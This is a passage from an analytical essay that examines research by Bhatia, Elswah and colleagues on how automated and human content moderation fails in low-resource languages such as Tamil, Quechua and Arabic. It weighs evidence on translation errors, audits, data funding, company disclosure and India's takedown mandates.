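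A global approach is easier for moderators to learn, and companies say it makes it harder for governments to influence them, but it also leaves gaps. Tamil users attributed the neglect of caste abuse to rules written in the United States that did not name caste as a basis for attacks. Quechua moderators worked with rules that had been translated from English into Spanish and then into Quechua, and that listed offensive terms with no meaning in Quechua.

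Local rules can close such gaps, but they can also restrict what people can say. TikTok's moderators would remove a video from a Gulf country of a woman in short sleeves but allow the same video from Tunisia. Videos about khat, a stimulant plant, were acceptable from Kenya but not from Tanzania. One Indian company barred criticism of Periyar, a social reformer celebrated in southern India, in Tamil but not in other Indian languages. JamiiForums, a Tanzanian forum with three million users, takes a third approach, assigning moderators to posts in their native language and following the norms of each country. CDT found this more promising, though it is unclear whether it would work for a platform hundreds of times larger.

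### Reviewers who cannot read the post

The clearest evidence that language causes errors concerns human reviewers. Under the global approach, a company may give a Tamil post to a reviewer who knows no Tamil, even if it employs Tamil speakers. Software translates some posts into English first, and the reviewer may never know which language the post was written in. A representative of one company told CDT that the company sometimes translated Quechua into Spanish for reviewers.

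In *Linguistic Inequity in Facebook Content Moderation*, Lien and Vishwanath tested how machine translation affects people's judgement of posts. They took four Mandarin posts from a leaked Facebook document, along with the English translations that Google Translate had produced for reviewers. People in Taiwan read the originals, people in the United States read the translations, and both groups said whether each post broke typical platform rules. After excluding respondents who objected to two or more obviously harmless posts, the researchers had 88 answers in Mandarin and 175 in English. The two groups differed by more than chance on three of the four posts. An insult meaning roughly "go die" had become "Monkey", and readers of the English were less likely to object to it. A remark about someone's fans had become "Die loyal fans", and readers of the English were more likely to object. Reviewers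 who rely on machine translation can therefore miss abuse or see it where there is none.

The experiment used only four posts, and the two groups differed in country and culture as well as in what they read. No group read an accurate English translation, so some of the disagreement may come from differences between Taiwanese and American ideas of what is offensive. Mandarin is also a high-resource language. Translation from Tamil or Quechua is probably worse, but the experiment did not test either language.

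Moderators can also make mistakes in a language they nominally share with the user. Companies assign Arabic-speaking moderators posts from anywhere in the Arab world, although the same word can mean different things in different countries. For example, *qar'a* means a bottle of water in Algeria and a pumpkin in Tunisia. Moderators told Elswah and colleagues that most mistakes came from not understanding the language. Moderators in CDT's studies also reported quotas of 700 to 1,000 items a day, which would leave 29 to 41 seconds for each item in an eight-hour shift.

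These accounts support part of the fourth premise, since poor knowledge of a language leads to bad decisions. But the premise is about automated moderation, and in these accounts people make the decisions. Software translates posts and sometimes chooses which ones people see. Users who try to disguise posts from filters make the work harder for both software and reviewers.

### Missing tools and the classifier in Sri Lanka

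Another difficulty for the premise is that companies have been slow to adopt automated moderation in Tamil at all, as Bhatia and Elswah report in their Tamil study. When a Tamil fact-checker asked a company why its subtitling tool did not support the language, the company replied that Tamil speakers were under 2% of the world's population. If a platform has no Tamil classifier, the abuse it leaves up may be evidence that Tamil speakers need more automation, as Bhatia and Elswah argue, but it is not evidence of what happens when a company relies on a bad classifier.

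The best-known failures of this kind took place in Sri Lanka. In 2018, companies were accused of failing to moderate incitement before widespread riots, and Meta apologised in 2020 for the effects on human rights. According to a former policy lead at a US company, the usual story after the 2019 Easter Sunday bombings was that the company had no classifiers in Tamil or Sinhala and hate speech went unchecked. The lead agreed that this was true at first, but said that the company at some point deployed "Green Lantern", which the lead believed to be a hate speech classifier, and that it "was able to contain hate speech in those local languages". The lead thought the company kept it quiet because companies do not want outsiders to know that they have such capabilities.

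This account is one anonymous former lead's recollection. It includes no error rates, and the former lead was not certain what the tool was. If the account is right, a company built a useful classifier for two languages with little digital text, several years before the current generation of models, once a crisis had made it worthwhile. Some of the blame would then fall on a lack of will rather than a shortage of data. The former lead was unsure which was responsible.

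### Attempts to measure errors directly

An auditor would need random samples of the posts a platform removed and those it left up, in several languages, to test the fourth premise properly. The samples would have to record whether software or a person made each decision. No published study of these four languages has had access to such data. The Middle East Institute noted that Facebook once reported finding 94.5% of hate speech before any user complained, but did not publish success rates for individual languages. An overall rate like that could hide very poor performance in Tamil.

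The study by Magdy and colleagues is the closest thing to an independent audit of removals. They collected 448 Arabic posts that Facebook had deleted, most of them about the 2021 Israeli-Palestinian conflict, and had ten Arab annotators judge each one. About 60% saw no breach of Facebook's standards, and 71% would personally have left the posts up. The posts came from users who answered an appeal on one researcher's Facebook page, and 93% of those users considered Facebook "highly biased". The annotators may have shared the users' sympathies, though the researchers told them to set their own positions aside. The study also has no English posts for comparison and cannot show whether software, a reviewer or a government was behind each deletion. It does establish that many Arabic speakers interpret Facebook's rules differently from Facebook.

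Lien and Vishwanath cite more direct evidence, an internal Facebook document according to which algorithms for detecting terrorist content in Arabic were wrong 77% of the time in the Middle East and North Africa. What this figure means depends on what Facebook counted. If 77% of the flagged posts were harmless, the figure lies between the shares for the two classifiers in the invented example, 52% and 83%. A fairly accurate classifier can produce so many false flags when real terrorist content is rare. Showing that Arabic speakers fared worse than others would require the same figure for English.

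Even with full access, auditors would have to decide what counts as an error, and experts often disagree about this. Iyer (2025), in *What a New Study Reveals About Content Moderation in Tigray*, describes a project in which seven experts spent four months labelling posts about the war in northern Ethiopia, using rules based on X's. They disagreed on 71% of the posts at first and still disagreed on 40% after discussing them. Labels chosen by majority vote differed from labels agreed in discussion in 51% of cases. Audits of the same platform could therefore report quite different error rates, depending on how their judges settled disagreements.

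## What Bhatia asks of companies, funders and governments

Bhatia's fifth premise is that moderation errors harm some people more than others. It combines a claim about free expression, that people lose posts that break no rule or stop writing them, with a claim about equity, that the errors mostly affect groups with less money and political power. A reader can accept either claim without the other, and the two lead to different remedies.

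### Free expression and equity

Some Tamil speakers now blur symbols or crop images before posting. The academic who lost newspaper clippings from the 1980s told Bhatia and Elswah that there was no longer any reason to be on the platform. A former moderator in India also warned about self-censorship, but blamed it mainly on the country's "democratic climate" and called removals by platforms "a matter of inconvenience".

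Poor moderation in Quechua sometimes gives people more freedom. Several speakers told Elswah and colleagues that they posted in Quechua when they expected a platform to remove the same message in Spanish. The free-expression claim is therefore stronger for languages where platforms remove too much than for languages they mostly ignore.

To support its equity claim, *Think Outside the Data* cites a 2021 report that Meta spent 87% of its misinformation budget on the United States, where 10% of its users lived. A former Meta employee told the researchers that the safety team put the US first because most revenue came from Western markets. Unequal spending does not prove unequal error rates, but the paper also cites research in which Google's Perspective API underestimated toxicity in Swahili and Hindi and rated similar English and German text more accurately. Inequality also exists among speakers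 of the same language. A Tamil journalist expected a Dalit woman, from the bottom of the caste hierarchy, to be worse off if she spoke Tamil than if she spoke English.

If a platform switched off automated removal in Tamil, it would wrongly remove fewer posts, which helps free expression, but Tamil speakers would have less protection from abuse than English speakers. A platform could also treat all languages equally by flagging harmless posts at the same high rate in each, as PolyGuard roughly did in the tests described earlier. Free expression is a reason for limits on software, notice to users and a right of appeal, while equity is a reason to spend more on neglected languages.

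Bhatia wants companies to catch harmful posts and to avoid wrongful removals, but these aims can conflict. Some specialists interviewed for *Think Outside the Data* urged companies to prioritize catching harmful posts, which usually means more wrongful removals if the classifier stays the same.

### Why nobody pays for better data

In their 2023 commentary, Nicholas and Bhatia describe the shortage of text as a free-rider problem. Companies can use text on the public web without using it up, and a company that improves the text cannot stop competitors from using it. Suppose a clean collection of Tigrinya text would cost $1 million to make and publish, and would be worth $300,000 to each of ten companies. Together they would gain $3 million, but a company that paid alone would lose $700,000, so each has a reason to wait for another to pay. Academics have little reason to do the work instead,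 because many small languages have no dedicated journals or conferences and research on them attracts less attention.

This is a good argument for outside funding, but it explains only part of the shortage. Social media companies hold huge numbers of posts that are not on the public web. A company that trained a model on its own users' Tamil posts, or paid people to label them, could keep the results to itself. Nicholas and Bhatia mention this possibility in a footnote but set it aside because of legal, privacy and public relations problems.

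They also suggest, more simply, that a company may never earn back what it spends on languages spoken in poorer countries. Companies could share the cost if free-riding were the only obstacle, but sharing helps much less if the languages are unprofitable for all of them. Still, companies sometimes pay for small languages. Meta trained a translation model on more than 200 languages, and months later Google announced an initiative to cover 1,000. In *Lost in Translation*, Nicholas and Bhatia call this an arms race that rewards the number of languages over how well a model works in each.

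*Think Outside the Data*, by Farhana Shahid, Mona Elswah and Aditya Vashistha, puts more of the blame on companies' control of data. They interviewed 22 specialists in Tamil, Swahili, Maghrebi Arabic, Quechua and related technology. Those in industry had easy access to users' posts, but academics did not, and they lost more access when Meta closed CrowdTangle, a research tool for public posts, and when X and Reddit restricted access to their data. TikTok gave access only to researchers in the US and Europe. A Swahili researcher said Kenyans had spread hatred with the word *madoadoa* ("spots") around the 2007 election and with a phrase from a popular song in 2022, but researchers had no data to study the change.

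More text would not solve every problem the specialists described. Software often reduces words to their roots before analysing them, and tools designed around English do this badly in Tamil, where one root can take thousands of forms. One tool cut a word for nipples, common in sexual harassment, down to a root meaning "sprout", and the model then ignored it. Companies also had Kenyan workers label content in Swahili dialects the workers did not understand.

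The study is not an independent check on Bhatia. Elswah is her co-author at CDT, the acknowledgements thank Bhatia for her support, and many of the interviewees would gain from the funding and data access it recommends. The interviewees' complaints about models concern older systems such as mBERT and XLM-R. The evidence about data access is stronger because companies restricted access publicly.

### Paying local researchers

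Nicholas and Bhatia want governments, foundations and the research funds of technology companies to pay for the missing data. Their main precedent is LORELEI, a programme that DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran from 2015 to 2020 to help American humanitarian teams work in low-resource languages. The programme produced many high-quality datasets that still improve models.

Nicholas and Bhatia object to how DARPA spent the $26 million for LORELEI. All of it went to large American universities and defence contractors, and none went directly to researchers from the language communities. DARPA also wanted systems that could adapt quickly to any new language from a little text. Nicholas and Bhatia think this suits basic translation but not moderation, which needs detailed knowledge of one place. Four months earlier, in *Lost in Translation*, they had been more favourable, calling LORELEI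 "a good first step".

They would instead fund groups that know which datasets are missing, such as Masakhane (African languages), AmericasNLP (Indigenous languages of the Americas) and ARBML (Arabic). The example to follow is EVALITA, the Italian competition that exposed the *sfiga* error. Researchers contribute datasets, teams compete to build the best system for each, and the published results attract more researchers. Google has used some of the data to improve its Italian moderation.

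LORELEI supports the claim that public money can produce data that companies would not pay for. It does not show that local groups would have produced better data, since DARPA did not fund any for comparison. EVALITA is an easier case than most, because Italy is a rich country with an established association of computational linguists.

### What companies should do

Disclosure is the cheapest remedy. Nicholas and Bhatia ask companies to publish where they use language models, in which languages, and how much text from each language went into training. In 2025, Elswah and colleagues also asked platforms to tell each user whether software or a person made the decision, whether the software was trained on the language of the post, which rule the post broke and how to appeal. Bhatia and Elswah, also in 2025, would have platforms say whether a government had asked for the removal and put the request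 in a public archive such as Harvard's Lumen database. Disclosure could show abusive users which languages a company moderates badly, although Quechua speakers had already worked this out without it.

Bhatia and Nicholas also want companies to use models "within narrow remits", but they do not define the phrase. It could mean letting software sort posts for human reviewers but not delete them, or letting it delete only certain kinds of post. These policies would have very different effects, so the recommendation is hard to apply or test.

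Bhatia and Elswah propose that the people who hear appeals be proficient in every language in which the company has deployed the system. Appeals help only people whose posts a platform has removed. They also recommend better reporting channels, with prompt replies in the user's language, for people targeted by abusive posts that stay up.

Native speakers should test systems before deployment and keep testing them as the language changes. Bhatia and Elswah point companies to existing resources, including Uli, a project for which two Indian nonprofits had experts on gender and communal violence label posts in Tamil, Hindi and Indian English. They also recommend IndicMMLU-Pro, a set of general-knowledge questions in Indian languages. Uli is much more relevant, since a model could answer such questions in Tamil and still miss a caste slur.

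The four-language study also recommends that companies write rules with users from each region, while leaving room to challenge local norms, and give moderators longer training, better pay and psychological support. Elswah and colleagues want companies to judge moderators more by accuracy than by speed. Moderators' accuracy also affects automated systems, which are trained on their decisions.

### The case against legal mandates

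Bhatia and Nicholas argue in *Lost in Translation* that no government should require automated detection or removal, in any language. They also oppose laws that require it indirectly, by setting deadlines too short for people to meet. A company that faces a penalty for leaving an illegal post up, but none for deleting a lawful one, has a reason to lower the threshold at which its software removes posts. A worse classifier will delete more lawful posts for each additional illegal post it catches.

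Since 20 February 2026, India has required platforms to remove content within three hours of a government or court order, down from 36, according to ThePrint's *36-hr takedown window cut to 3 hrs* (2026). A summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content*, lists wider duties to detect content proactively, and Freshfields' *India targets deepfakes and AI generated content* describes a requirement for filtering technology.

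The three-hour deadline fits Bhatia's argument only loosely. It starts with an order that identifies the post, so a company does not need a classifier to find it. But three hours leaves very little time for someone who reads Tamil to decide whether the order is lawful or too broad. The filtering requirement directly mandates automation, though it targets synthetic media such as deepfakes, not hate speech written in Tamil.

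Indian officials can have social media posts removed under two sections of the Information Technology Act, according to Hindustan Times' *The government's two routes to getting social media posts taken down, explained* (2026). Section 69A allows blocking orders on specified grounds, and Section 79 targets unlawful content. Singh reports in *‘Bid to eliminate the messenger’* that officials have used Section 79 against posts by journalists, activists and political parties, with little transparency or legal recourse.

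Court challenges have not settled the matter. Benwal (2026) reports in *Bombay High Court Adjourns Sine Die Petition Filed By Kunal Kamra* that in September 2026 the court indefinitely adjourned petitions against Sahyog, the government's portal for removal notices. On 25 November an official of the opposition Congress party's youth wing asked the Delhi High Court to strike down a central part of what Sinha (2026), in *India’s Opposition Party Takes Meta’s Automated Takedowns to Court*, calls India's automated content-blocking mandate. The petition alleges that Meta's systems suppress lawful political speech. This is one side's claim, but Sinha also attributes a surge of restrictions on Meta's platforms to the mandate. The complaint would still apply if Meta's software understood every Indian language perfectly.

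Sri Lanka's Online Safety Act also requires platforms to remove illegal or harmful content. Bhatia and Elswah report that companies interpret the Indian and Sri Lankan laws broadly and that compliance is often hardest for small local platforms.

Bhatia objects to laws that impose a technology, which leaves room for other regulation. *Think Outside the Data* calls for laws that would make companies hire local moderators, give researchers data and publish accuracy figures for low-resource languages. As an example of useful pressure, it cites India's Information Technology Rules of 2021, which made large platforms appoint grievance officers in the country. An amendment to those rules set the three-hour deadline. Local staff may understand the language better, but a government can also pressure them more easily.

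### Cost, abuse and censorship

The most practical objection is that human review in every language costs too much. Representatives of Indian companies told Bhatia and Elswah that both reviewers and automated tools were expensive, and that their companies prioritized content they might be legally liable for. Bhatia and Elswah reply that companies can use free datasets, hire translators on contract and reserve native speakers for borderline posts and appeals.

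That would reduce the cost, but other recommendations would raise it. A platform that received 7,000 Tamil appeals a day would need ten moderators if each handled 700, the lower of the quotas that moderators described to CDT. Halving the quota to improve accuracy would raise the number to twenty. JamiiForums relies mainly on human moderators, but it operates on a far smaller scale.

The rule on appeals also implies that a company that cannot afford Tamil reviewers should not use the software in Tamil, which might leave more abuse up. Nicholas and Bhatia see harm both in hasty deployment and in waiting for better data, and call this "a wicked problem". They would leave the decision to bodies that bring together governments, companies and affected users, convened by organisations such as the United Nations. But they give these bodies no standard to apply, such as an error rate above which a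 company should keep a tool switched off.

Better tools could also make censorship easier. Nicholas and Bhatia warn that governments can use automated systems to suppress dissent. Some Quechua speakers now avoid removal because models understand the language poorly, and a better model would change that. As safeguards, Nicholas and Bhatia recommend disclosure, appeals and no government mandates for automated moderation. But companies submit government requests to Lumen voluntarily, and India already has a mandate. Open datasets carry the same risk because governments can use them too. The commentary asks funders to support research into such harms alongside the data, which would help people understand the risk but wouldn't remove it.

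### What has changed since January 2025

Bhatia and Elswah note in their Tamil study that Meta changed its policy on hateful conduct in January 2025 and moved towards relying more on user reports and less on proactive detection. The change may reduce wrongful removals by software, but it also makes reporting channels more important, and Bhatia and Elswah criticise those channels. Platforms do not always translate their rules accurately into Tamil, and some forms do not let a user report several posts together, which can be necessary to show a pattern of harassment. One LGBTQ+ content creator in India did not know how to ask a platform for help.

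User reports are also open to abuse. Elswah and colleagues found that groups in North and East Africa organised mass reporting to get pages removed, sometimes because ordinary reports had failed and sometimes to silence opponents. Reports can work well, as on one Indian-language forum in the Tamil study, where moderators explained the rules in public posts and then trusted users to point out violations. Meta would need to do something similar in hundreds of languages.

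There is little sign that large platforms have adopted Bhatia's other remedies. Elswah and colleagues reported in June 2025 that few companies seemed to use the slur lists and tools that researchers had built for them. In *Think Outside the Data*, a Quechua linguist says that Google responded to an approach by proposing that the linguist's group work for free. More encouragingly, the same paper reports that the AI company Cohere worked with the research group HausaNLP to add African-language data to its multilingual model Aya, though Cohere does not run a social network. Platforms may have made unannounced improvements, as one apparently did in Sri Lanka after 2019, but outsiders cannot check while companies do not disclose which languages their systems cover or how accurate they are.
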